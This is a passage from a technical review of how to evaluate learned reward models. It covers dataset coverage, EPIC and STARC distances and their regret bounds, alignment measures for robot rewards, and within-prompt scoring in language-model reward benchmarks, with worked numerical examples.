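
These distances are again multiplied by 1,000. Mirage comes first in every column.

Ind preserves the order of the four learned rewards but makes them much harder to tell apart. The worst model's distance is only 1.6 times the best model's, compared with about 22 times on ordinary random data. The learned models had little or no training on transitions like those in Ind, so their outputs on them are probably close to arbitrary, which gives good and bad models more similar distances.

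Jail fails because it covers too few states. Regress, which trained nearly perfect policies, has an EPIC distance of 0.705 from the true reward on Jail, so the correlation between the two is almost exactly zero. The true reward probably varies so little within the square that small errors outweigh the variation. Data from the bad policy also change the ranking, by swapping the two AIRL rewards. Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking changes on only one of these distributions, but their figures show changes on two.

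Neither failure is obvious from the size of the dataset. An evaluator could collect millions of transitions from Jail or Ind, get very precise distances and still choose a poor reward model.

### Varying the effort of a planner

Mixing two policies is simple in a small maze. For their flight tasks, Bewley and colleagues wanted a continuous range of skill, so they varied how extensively a planner searched for good actions. The planner, PETS, predicts the outcomes of action sequences using neural networks, which the researchers had already trained on 100,000 transitions from random flying.

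They built each evaluation dataset as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, draw the number of planning rounds from 1 to 50 and the number of action sequences per round from 4 to 50.
2. In the current state, sample that many sequences of ten actions and predict the outcome of each.
3. Score the predicted outcomes with the true reward and keep the best 25% of the sequences.
4. Move the sampling distribution towards the best sequences, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of rounds.
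5. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, then plan again from the new state.
6. Record the whole episode, and repeat until there are 200 trajectories for the task.

The planner considers four sequences before each action at the lowest settings and 2,500 at the highest. The trajectories ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random.

The method takes little compute because it doesn't require training any policies, and every reward model gets the same test. However, most of the data may come from fairly competent flying. The planner's standard setting is ten rounds of 20 sequences, or 200 in total. If the random draws were uniform, nearly four in five episodes would have used more than 200 sequences.

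The more serious limitation is that the planner always tries to maximise the true reward. Its bad flights are failed attempts at the right goal, so they may not resemble the flights of a policy that successfully maximises a faulty reward model. A researcher could cover such behaviour by having the planner pursue other rewards in some episodes, including each candidate reward model, and then evaluating all the candidates on the combined dataset. The dataset would then depend on the candidates, so a model added later would have an advantage unless the researcher also added trajectories that exploit it.

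The recipe needs a true reward that a program can compute. Without one, a researcher could give the planner several rough, hand-written goals and ask people to judge the results.

### Trees and neural networks on the flight tasks

Bewley and colleagues used their datasets to compare neural networks with reward trees. A reward tree sorts transitions with a series of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives every transition in the same final group, or leaf, the same reward. People can read such a model, and the researchers wanted to know how much less accurate it is than a neural network. They built trees in two ways, choosing each rule to reduce either the number of wrongly predicted preferences or the variance of the estimated rewards within each group.

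The three tasks use increasingly complicated true rewards. Follow, the formation-flying task, has a simple linear reward. In Chase, the aircraft has to stay 20 units from an erratic target and loses 100 points for each step below an altitude of 50. Land's reward combines 11 weighted terms with four penalties.

Each model learned from 1,000 preferences among 200 trajectories, and the researchers repeated the training ten times. They measured regret as the loss in median true return compared with planning on the true reward, divided by the loss from acting at random. Zero is as good as using the true reward, and 1 is as bad as random flying. The table gives the median of ten repeats:

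| Model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.014 |
| Tree built to predict preferences | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Tree built to reduce variance | 0.284 | 0.126 | 0.062 |

On the shared datasets, the preference-based trees generally had higher reward correlation and Kendall's tau than the variance-based trees, which matches their lower regret. Neural networks only sometimes did slightly better than the preference-based trees on these measures, although their median regret was lower on all three tasks. Results also differed slightly between the two measures.

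In Follow and Land, the preference-based trees predicted the training preferences more accurately than the neural networks did, but their regret was higher. Part of their accuracy advantage may be overfitting, because the trees were built to directly minimise errors on those preferences. Bewley and colleagues conclude that learning a good policy and reproducing preferences are different problems.

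They reached a similar conclusion by mapping all 30 models for each task according to how similarly the models ranked the shared trajectories. Models further from the true reward tended to produce worse policies, but there were exceptions.

One of the Chase trees contains a small natural counterpart to the mirage state. The tree has 17 leaves, and its rewards correlate with the true rewards at 0.903 over the training trajectories. But one leaf contains a single transition, in which the aircraft was more than 73 units from its target. Because that transition came from one of the best trajectories, the tree gave the leaf more reward than seems justified. The planner still did well with this tree, so the error evidently did no harm there, but a dataset with few states at such distances could not reveal it.

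### Replay buffers and exploration

Many reinforcement learning agents store their training transitions in a replay buffer. An evaluator can reuse this data, which ranges from poor early behavior to skilled later behavior. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the coverage of other datasets relative to replay data. But one agent's buffer contains only what that agent tried while pursuing one reward, so buffers from several agents with different goals are likely to cover more states.

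Another option is to train a policy to explore as widely as possible, without any reward for the task. The usual objective is entropy, which for pairs of states and actions is

H = −Σ p(s, a) log p(s, a)

where p(s, a) is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s. Entropy is highest when the policy visits all possible pairs equally often. The same paper compares two policies on a five-by-five grid, one entirely random and the other an expert that acts at random half the time. The random policy has the higher entropy.

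How much a policy explores also depends on the environment. The paper describes a policy that never opens doors. It explores many rooms thoroughly if the doors are open, but only one if they are shut. Training a policy to maximise entropy would encourage it to open them.

Exploration data are best combined with expert and partly skilled data, because high state entropy alone isn't enough for testing reward models. In a complex task, most reachable states may be of no interest, and an explorer that spreads its time evenly across them will spend little of it on skilled behaviour. For example, only a narrow set of movements makes a robot run, while countless others make it fall over.

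For a task with a clear goal, a researcher can also build the sets of good and bad examples separately. *How to Solve Contextual Goal-Oriented Problems with Offline Datasets?* (2024) does this for tasks such as AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a specified place. Known goal examples form the positive set. The negative set pairs the goals with all the states in a collection of ordinary trajectories, except for pairs that meet the goal, which a program removes. The researchers then plot the rewards that each model gives to the two sets. Outliers in the negative set deserve particular attention because one non-goal state with a very high reward may be enough to attract a policy.

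### Existing offline datasets

Public datasets for offline reinforcement learning save the work of collecting data, but many are too narrow to test rewards. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* examined 17 tasks from D4RL, a popular collection, in 2023. These are some of the scores with the true rewards and with the uninformative ones described earlier, which give every transition the dataset's average reward or zero:

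| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, many goals | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |

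Degradation is the gap between the true reward's score and the best of the other three scores, divided by the gap between the true reward's score and the worst of those three. For the small maze it is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87.3%. Only five of the 17 tasks reached the researchers' threshold of 20%. On the others, a policy's success is weak evidence that its reward model was good. Each estimate comes from three random seeds, so tasks near the threshold could easily fall on either side of it.

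The resemblance between offline training and plain imitation explains only part of this. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that on several Hopper datasets, policies trained on zero, random or even negated rewards often did much better than imitation. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions whose consequences the data don't show. If recording stops when the robot falls, the data contain nothing that happens afterwards, so a pessimistic agent tries to stay upright whatever the rewards are. The researchers saw similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets. They also conclude that broader data can make offline learning more sensitive to wrong rewards, and evaluators need that sensitivity.

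These results concern training policies on the data. A zero reward would not pass a correlation test on the same datasets, because correlation is undefined for a constant. But the missing failures can also hide errors from a correlation test. If no transition starts with the robot on the ground, a model that gives a high reward for lying there can get a perfect score.

### Checking the dataset

The evaluation dataset should be separate from the training data, because a model usually does best on data like those it learned from. In PointMaze, Regress and Pref trained on fresh samples from the coverage distribution, while the AIRL models learned from 100,000 steps of expert behaviour. The distances therefore favoured Regress and Pref to some extent, although the returns of the trained policies confirm that these two models were better. An evaluator should hold out whole trajectories, since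 neighbouring transitions are so similar that randomly splitting them would put near-copies in both sets.

An evaluation dataset should be published with coverage statistics. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes two simple ones. SACo is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size, and TQ is the normalised average return. With continuous states, nearly every pair is distinct, so the evaluator has to group similar pairs before counting them.

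SACo doesn't show how evenly the data are spread. If a dataset contains four state-action pairs with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, SACo counts all four, but the exponential of the entropy, which is the effective number of equally common pairs, is only about 1.2. TQ has a similar weakness. The same average return can come from uniformly mediocre trajectories or from a mixture of excellent and terrible ones, so it is better to show the whole distribution of returns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* also lists the distribution of episode lengths and the ratio of the highest reward in the data to the highest attainable one.

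A dataset can cover many states and still have too little data near good behaviour. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of offline learning for job scheduling, measures how densely each dataset covers the area around high-quality trajectories. Its random dataset was broad and not severely sparse in that area. The study treats this density as a precondition for good performance and breadth as the main reason for it. The finding is about training schedulers where all trajectories have the same length, but the check is just as useful for comparing rewards.

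*Reweight the data.* An evaluator can give each transition a weight and compute a weighted correlation, to find out whether the ranking of the models depends on the original mix. Suppose 40 of 4,000 transitions come from low altitude. Giving each of them a weight of 99, and the rest a weight of 1, makes low altitude half of the total. The price is precision, which depends on the effective sample size:

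(Σw)² / Σw² = 7,920² / 396,000 ≈ 158

The 4,000 transitions now provide about as much information as 158 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't help with states that the dataset lacks.

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) combines a fraction λ of data from the policy of interest with a fraction 1 − λ of existing data, and repeats the evaluation for different values of λ. Most of the methods it tests get worse as λ approaches zero. The study estimates the value of policies, but someone comparing reward models could similarly vary the share of expert, random or exploratory data and report any change in the ranking.

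*Compute confidence intervals over trajectories.* The transitions in one trajectory resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes a result look too certain. For a simple average over 200 trajectories of 20 steps, with a correlation of 0.5 between steps of the same trajectory, the effective sample size is 4,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 381. The bootstrap handles this if the evaluator resamples whole trajectories:

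1. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the 200 in the dataset, allowing repeats.
2. Compute every model's score on this sample.
3. Record the difference in score between each pair of models.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Using the same resampled trajectories for both models removes much of the shared noise from their difference. Gleave and colleagues resampled whole episodes this way for return correlation.

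A wide interval can indicate a rare fault. Mirage's interval on random data spans a factor of ten, presumably because the result depends on a few visits to the mirage state. The intervals for the four learned rewards are within 1% of their averages. But Mirage's interval on expert data is tiny, and the result is completely wrong. Resampling shows how much the result depends on which trajectories were recorded, but it can't reveal a region that none of them visited.

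An evaluator can test a dataset's coverage by planting a faulty reward. The evaluator copies the reference reward, raises it in one place where a policy could do harm, and scores the altered copy along with the real candidates. If the copy scores better than models known to be good, the data don't cover that place well enough. For the flight tasks, a low-altitude bonus would be a sensible choice. The evaluator should train a policy or run a planner once to confirm that the fault leads to bad behaviour. Ideally, the evaluator plants several faults in different places and chooses them before collecting the data, so that the dataset isn't built around the test.

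## What closeness on a dataset guarantees about policies

A developer usually measures the distance between a reward model and the reference to predict how well a policy trained on the model will do. Some theorems show that a small distance bounds the policy's regret. These bounds all depend on how well the dataset covers the behaviour of policies that nobody has trained yet, and they are often too loose to be useful.

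### EPIC's regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for the EPIC distance. Let R be the reference reward and M the reward model. An agent that follows M's optimal policy instead of R's has a regret under R of at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

- D is the EPIC distance between R and M on the coverage distribution.
- ‖R‖₂ is the L2 norm of R, which measures how large the rewards are.
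- K measures how poorly the dataset covers the two optimal policies.

K is the smallest number such that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the dataset contains it. If a transition makes up 0.1% of the dataset and one of the optimal policies has a 50% chance of making it at some step, K is at least 500. If an optimal policy makes a transition that the dataset lacks, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no limit. This is why the Mirage reward could have a tiny distance on expert data and still produce terrible policies.

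K can be large even with ideal data, because the condition applies to each time step separately. Suppose both optimal policies follow the same loop of 20 transitions. Each transition then makes up 5% of the data recorded from these policies. But at any given step, each policy makes one particular transition with certainty, so K is 20.

To see how loose the bound is, suppose every reward is either 1 or −1, and take ‖R‖₂ as the root-mean-square reward, which is then 1. Returns lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so regret can never exceed 2/(1 − γ). The bound says something new only if it is lower than that, which requires D to be below 1/(8K):

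| K | Distance needed for a useful bound | Correlation needed | Bound at a distance of 0.03, as a multiple of the largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.969 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.00625 | 0.99992 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.000125 | 0.99999997 | 240 |
| 4,096 | 0.00003 | 0.999999998 | 983 |

The Regress model had a distance of about 0.03 in PointMaze, where policies trained with it were nearly perfect. At that distance, with K = 20, the theorem would not have ruled out the worst possible policy. The distance needed in the last row is smaller than the estimated distance between PointMaze's true reward and itself, which should be zero but was 0.00004 to 0.00006 because of estimation error.

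The value of 4,096 comes from a small environment with 32 states and four actions. If the data are spread evenly over every conceivable transition, K is at most the number of transitions, which is 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096. If each action can lead to only five states, leaving out the impossible transitions lowers this limit to 32 × 4 × 5 = 640. This is the formal reason for the advice to cover plausible transitions broadly and skip impossible ones. The bound is tightest when the data resemble the behaviour of the two optimal policies, but finding those policies requires training on both rewards, which the evaluator wanted to avoid.

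In continuous environments, the exact same transition almost never occurs twice, so K is not useful. Gleave and colleagues instead assume that rewards change only gradually between similar transitions, and replace K with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to be moved to match another. The dataset then only needs to contain transitions similar to those the policy makes.

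Unlike rollouts, the bound extends to environments the evaluator has never seen, because the EPIC distance doesn't depend on the dynamics. Only K changes from one environment to the next. The distance can also be a better guide in practice than the theorem suggests. In a 2020 PointMaze experiment, distance and policy regret tracked each other closely while the reward models were training.

### Regret as a share of what is achievable

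Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* (2023, revised 2024) that EPIC's bound limits the wrong quantity. A regret of 2 is trivial if the best policy earns 1,000 more than the worst, but a complete failure if it earns only 2 more. They therefore divide regret by the difference between the best and worst policies' expected returns.

They define two properties that a distance d can have in a given environment. Both concern any two policies π₁ and π₂ where M rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, so that training on M could replace π₁ with π₂:

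- d is sound if there is a constant U such that the true return lost in any such replacement is at most U × d(R, M) × the range of returns under R.
- d is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any R and M, at least one such replacement loses L × d(R, M) × the range or more. The distance must also be zero between two rewards that are both indifferent among all policies.

If d is sound, a small enough distance guarantees low regret. If d is complete, low regret guarantees a small distance, so regret cannot be low when the distance is large. Because the definitions cover every pair of policies, they also apply when training stops well before reaching an optimal policy.

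Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. The following example shows why. An agent chooses action a or b, and a fair coin then decides whether it goes to state 1 or state 2, whatever it chose. Both rewards pay 10 for state 2 and −10 for state 1. The reference R also pays 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, while the model M does the reverse:

| Action and next state | R | M |
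|---|---|---|
| a, state 2 | 11 | 9 |
| a, state 1 | −9 | −11 |
| b, state 2 | 9 | 11 |
| b, state 1 | −11 | −9 |

If all states, actions and transitions are equally common in the data, every average in EPIC's canonical form is zero, so canonicalisation leaves both rewards unchanged. The correlation is 99/101, or 0.98, and the EPIC distance is 0.10. But a policy trained on M always chooses b, which is the worst possible policy under R. Raising the payments for the coin toss from 10 to 100 reduces the distance to 0.01 without making the policy any better.

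EPIC's regret bound still holds here, but it is uninformative. As the coin payments grow, ‖R‖₂ grows and the distance shrinks, but their product is always 1, so the bound stays at 16K/(1 − γ). The actual regret is 2/(1 − γ), the entire range of returns.

In EPIC's defence, it was designed to be independent of the dynamics. In an environment where a always leads to state 2 and b to state 1, a is better under both rewards. If the actions are swapped, b is better under both. Treating R and M as similar is reasonable for someone who doesn't know where the model will be used, because the two rewards agree about the outcomes with the largest values, but it is a serious mistake for someone who knows that the coin is fair.

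A measure for unknown environments can't be complete either, because no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that always moves the agent to a random state, whatever action it takes. If rewards depend only on the state, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are.

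Some of EPIC's false alarms involve rewards that rank policies identically under any dynamics. Suppose one reward gives 1 for taking action a in state 1 and staying there, 0.1 for taking action a in state 1 and moving to state 2, and 0 otherwise. Another reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Both rank policies by how much they take action a in state 1, whatever the dynamics. But with two states, two actions, γ = 0.5 and all eight transitions equally common, their EPIC distance is about 0.74, slightly more than the distance between two unrelated rewards.

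### The STARC recipe

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it is a family of distances that share a recipe:

1. Canonicalise each reward, so that functions that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution become identical.
2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its size, so that positive scaling no longer matters. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
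3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

There is more than one way to do each step. The most practical method for the first is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's real dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow it from the start.

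Averaging over real next states removes S′-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ cancels because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which offsets the terms it adds to the reward. In the coin example, the coin-toss rewards average to zero, so VAL assigns 1 to action a and −1 to action b under R, and the opposite under M. STARC therefore assigns R and M the maximum possible distance, which is correct for this environment.

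Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is a sound and complete pseudometric that gives a distance of zero exactly when two rewards order all policies identically. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They also prove that sound and complete pseudometrics are unique up to bilipschitz equivalence, meaning that for any two of them, each is always between two fixed positive multiples of the other.

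The uniqueness result guarantees only that if a series of reward models approaches zero distance under one STARC metric, it does so under all of them. Two STARC metrics can still rank the same models differently. Suppose one metric is always between half and twice another. If the first gives two models distances of 0.10 and 0.15, the second could give them 0.20 and 0.08, which reverses the order.

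Soundness also guarantees only that some constant U exists, and U can be large. One version of the distance normalises by the range of returns and measures the largest difference on any transition. The steps of the proof then give U = 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 when γ is 0.95 and 200 when γ is 0.99. With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.001 therefore limits regret to 20% of the range of returns.

This guarantee is much better than EPIC's, but it is difficult to use because computing this version requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward and checking every transition. A version that averages squared differences over a dataset is easier to estimate, but its constant grows as the rarest transition gets rarer, so poor coverage weakens the guarantee just as a large K weakens EPIC's.

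### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. They created 192 environments and 16 pairs of random rewards in each. Two random rewards are almost always unrelated, so they moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 steps to get comparisons at a range of distances. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they found the optimal policy for each reward, computed its normalised regret under the other reward, and averaged the two regrets.

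The table shows how strongly the distances correlated with regret. DARD is a version of EPIC that accounts for the environment's dynamics, and VALPotential is a version of VAL that removes shaping but not S′-redistribution.

| Standard form | L2 norm in both steps | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.876 |
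| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

When all the distances use the L2 norm, as EPIC and DARD originally did, STARC is clearly the best. Based on squared correlations, EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and VAL for about 73%. The L1 norm, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, raises VAL's correlation to 0.873, or 76% of the variation.

STARC's lead mostly disappears when each method uses its best norms. VALPotential, which isn't a STARC metric, then scores highest, but it does well only with norms that weight each transition by its probability in the environment, which gives impossible transitions zero weight. This suggests that much of STARC's advantage comes from using the dynamics, and that there are simpler ways to use them. Weighting the L2 norm this way raises EPIC's score from 0.778 to 0.823.

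VAL is more dependable, though. It beat EPIC in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, and its correlation never fell below 0.70 when the rewards were normalised. EPIC's fell to 0.05 with the worst choice.

The test may also have favoured VAL. Most of the random rewards assigned an independent number to every combination of state, action and next state, so they varied a lot with outcomes that the agent couldn't control. Unlike EPIC, VAL averages out this variation. Rewards in real tasks often change more smoothly, and learned models make systematic errors rather than random ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues (2025) describe the advantage of VAL and VALPotential over EPIC and DARD as marginal.

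The second experiment, on the simulated robot arm Reacher, shows how hard it is to estimate a STARC distance in a continuous environment. With the L2 norm, distances run from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others:

| Reward | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
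| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 | Fairly small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are wrong. Two equivalent rewards received an estimate of 0.90, which would normally correspond to a correlation of only 0.6. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the calculation makes all noise positive, which inflates the distances, but that doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward was too small. A more likely explanation is that independent noise in the two standardised rewards pulls every estimate towards 1.41. If so, the noise makes good models look worse than they are and very bad ones look better.

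They argue that this isn't a fundamental problem if the aim is only to rank rewards. That is true if the noise is similar for every model, but if one model's values are harder to estimate than another's, the noise could change their order. An evaluator also can't use a noisy estimate in a regret bound, because the theorems apply to the true distance.

Nyanhongo and colleagues raise the more practical objection that VAL needs a value function V for every reward it compares. Finding V takes an iterative calculation in a small environment and training a neural network in a large one. They point out that this can take about as much computation as learning a policy, so the method loses much of the advantage of comparing rewards directly.

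Estimating V doesn't take quite the same effort as the rollout method, because the policy behind V stays fixed. The evaluator can choose a policy that is easy to simulate, such as a random one, and reuse its trajectories for every model. Using a fixed policy also avoids one fault of the rollout method, since it doesn't depend on training a policy to find a good strategy. But a neural network still has to fit the values accurately, and the Reacher result suggests that it may not.

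### A rare action that the model overrates

A rare error hardly changes a correlation, as explained earlier, and it hardly changes average error or pairwise accuracy either. Skalse and colleagues note that optimising a reward model necessarily changes the distribution of behaviour, so an error that was low on the test data may not stay low. A one-step task is enough to show how low test error can coexist with the worst possible regret.

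Suppose an agent chooses one of three actions. The evaluation dataset contains 10,000 choices, and the model is exactly right about two of the actions:

| Action | Times in the dataset | True reward | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4,995 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 4,995 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 10 | −1 | 2 |

The model's average absolute error is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.98, and it orders 99.6% of the pairs of different actions correctly. But a policy trained on it takes the harmful action every time and earns −1 instead of 1.

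Lowering the maximum average error allowed on the test doesn't solve the problem if the dataset can change too. For any threshold, there is a dataset in which the harmful action is rare enough for this model to pass, and the regret is still the entire range of returns.

If a fixed dataset contains every action, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. The good action's true reward is at least 1 higher than that of either of the other two actions, so a model that ranks one of them above the good action must have errors on that pair that add up to at least 1. If the rarest action makes up a share q of the data, the model's average error is then at least q. Any model with an average error below q therefore ranks the good action highest.

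For the dataset in the table, q is 0.001, so the evaluator would have to require an average error below 0.001. If the three actions were equally common, an average error below 0.33 would be enough, and the faulty model would miss that threshold with an error of 1. Broad coverage therefore makes the same guarantee much easier to obtain.

Covering every action gets harder as the number of actions grows, because the rarest of N actions makes up at most 1/N of the data. An agent with four actions and 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible action sequences. A reward model that scores whole sequences could be wrong about any of them, and no realistic dataset can include them all. The same problem applies to language models when each complete response counts as one action.

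Real reward models generalise from similar examples, so their errors aren't arbitrary. A model that is right about thousands of sequences is probably right about most others like them. But policy training pushes the policy towards the sequences with the highest scores, and some of those scores may be errors.

Keeping the policy close to the data can also provide a guarantee. Suppose the policy may take each action at most twice as often as it occurs in the dataset. The best such policy under the true reward takes the good action 99.9% of the time and the poor one 0.1%, which earns 0.999. A policy trained on the faulty model takes the harmful action 0.2% of the time and the good one otherwise, which earns 0.996. The regret falls from 2 to 0.003 with the same faulty model.

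In general, if neither the trained policy nor the policy it is compared with takes any action more than K times as often as it appears in the dataset, regret in a one-step task is at most 2K times the average error. Here K is 2 and the average error is 0.003, so regret is at most 4 × 0.003 = 0.012. K has the same role in EPIC's bound, but here the developer controls it instead of having to guess it.

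Developers more often use a penalty than a strict cap. A common choice is to subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices depart from a starting policy. If the starting policy matches the dataset, the best policy under the penalised score takes each action with a probability proportional to

(share in the dataset) × exp(model's reward / β)

For the faulty model, the harmful action's share depends strongly on β:

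| β | Share of harmful actions | Share of good actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays safe but still takes the poor action about 12% of the time. With a weak penalty, it exploits the error almost completely. The test score is the same in every row, so the developer can't use it to predict which of these policies to expect. A large enough error can outweigh the penalty at any value of β.

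### Similar weights, different robot behaviour

Researchers in human-robot interaction often compare reward functions without a dataset. The reward of a trajectory is usually a weighted sum of a few features, such as its length and the risk of collision. In simulations the true weights are known, so researchers can compare them with the learned weights. A common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 if they differ only in scale.

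*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that alignment can be a very poor predictor of how a robot will behave. In its example, a robot drives to a goal at constant speed and chooses how sharply to turn. The reward penalizes two features, the length of the path and the total jerkiness of the ride, and the user gives each a weight of 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4, so both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights.

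| Weights used for planning | User's reward, first goal | User's reward, second goal |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | −3.39 |

For the first goal, B's regret is 0.52 and A's is 0.08. For the second, B does as well as the user's own weights, while A's regret is 0.17. The alignment is the same for both goals because it doesn't depend on which paths are available.

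Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss of reward has no upper limit unless the alignment is exactly 1. For example, suppose the first of two routes has a length cost of 10 and no jerk cost, and the second has a jerk cost of 11 and no length cost. The user's weights give them rewards of −5 and −5.5, so the user prefers the first. Estimate B gives them −6 and −4.4, so the robot takes the second and the user loses 0.5. If both costs are 1,000 times larger, the robot makes the same choice and the user loses 500.

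Part of this result comes from scale, since larger costs make every difference larger. Dividing by the range of returns removes that effect, but the robot's choice is still misaligned. If these are the only two routes, the robot has chosen the worse one, so its normalised regret is 1 in both cases.

Their second theorem concerns the rollout method. It uses relative reward, which compares the user's reward for the robot's trajectory with the best achievable reward. A value of 1 is perfect. No matter how close to 1 the relative reward is in a training task, it can be arbitrarily close to 0 in some test tasks. A robot that has learned to carry dishes safely in one kitchen may do badly in another, even though its reward function uses the same features.

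These are worst cases, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations of a mobile robot, a car and a robot arm serving drinks. For each task they drew 100 random lists of weights, treated some as users and all of them as estimates, and repeated this 40 times. The table gives average rank correlations:

| Task | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in training and test tasks |
|---|---|---|
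| Mobile robot | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Car | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Drinks | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Alignment is a weak predictor in all three. On average, reward in one task predicts reward in another fairly well for the car and the drinks, but individual correlations vary widely. For the drinks task, they ranged from −0.17 to 1.00, so for some users the estimates that did better in training tended to do slightly worse in the test. The weights were also random, not learned. A learning algorithm would produce estimates closer to the truth, and these correlations may not apply to them.

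Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing learned rewards on several tasks, possibly chosen adversarially, to find where a reward does worst. An evaluator with a shared dataset can do something similar by including trajectories from many versions of the task, such as ones with different goals and obstacles, and reporting each model's lowest score on any version as well as its average. The evaluator could then easily spot a model that scores well overall but badly on one version before anyone trains a robot on it.

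## Fixed response sets for reward models of language models

Developers of language models routinely compare reward models on shared data. They collect prompts, gather several responses to each, label the better ones, and check whether a reward model scores those higher. The test is quick. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its benchmark takes about 8 minutes to run for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion.

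The ideas from control tasks apply to language models if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The episode then ends after one action, so there are no later rewards. Broad coverage means varied prompts, responses from many models, and many kinds of error. For example, if every wrong response in a set is off-topic, we can't use the set to test whether a reward model gives lower scores to responses with wrong dates.

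### Why scores are compared within a prompt

Suppose a reward model r gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y), and a second model adds an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

For any two responses to the same prompt, b(x) cancels in the difference between their scores, so the two models always rank the responses the same way. Bradley-Terry training on pairs that share a prompt uses only these differences, so the data don't determine b(x), which can take almost any value. b(x) also has no effect on training a language model, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. This is the start-state fault again, with the prompt as the start state.

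A correlation over all the responses at once can therefore be badly misleading:

| | True score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 8 | 9 |
| Prompt 2, response B | 9 | 8 |

Both columns have a mean of 5. The products of the deviations sum to 48 and the squared deviations sum to 50 in each column, so the pooled correlation is 48/50 = 0.96. But the model scores the wrong response higher for both prompts, so its within-prompt accuracy is 0. The high correlation only shows that the model scores every response to the second prompt higher than those to the first. If the evaluator first subtracts each prompt's average score, the correlation becomes −1.

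It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and reject a good model. A model that outputs (8, 9) for the first prompt and (1, 2) for the second picks the right response for both prompts, but its pooled correlation is −0.96.

The offset matters if a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by deleting every training example that scores below a fixed threshold. A test that only compares responses to the same prompt doesn't show whether a reward model is suitable for this.

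Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change within-prompt accuracy either, but it can change the result of training. Under the KL penalty described earlier, a response's probability depends on its score divided by β, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. For example, if β is 0.5 and two responses that were equally likely before training have scores that differ by 1, the trained policy picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. With doubled scores, it does so 98% of the time. A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of scores may therefore need to adjust β, even if the two models have the same accuracy. Rescaling doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

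### How RewardBench 2 was built

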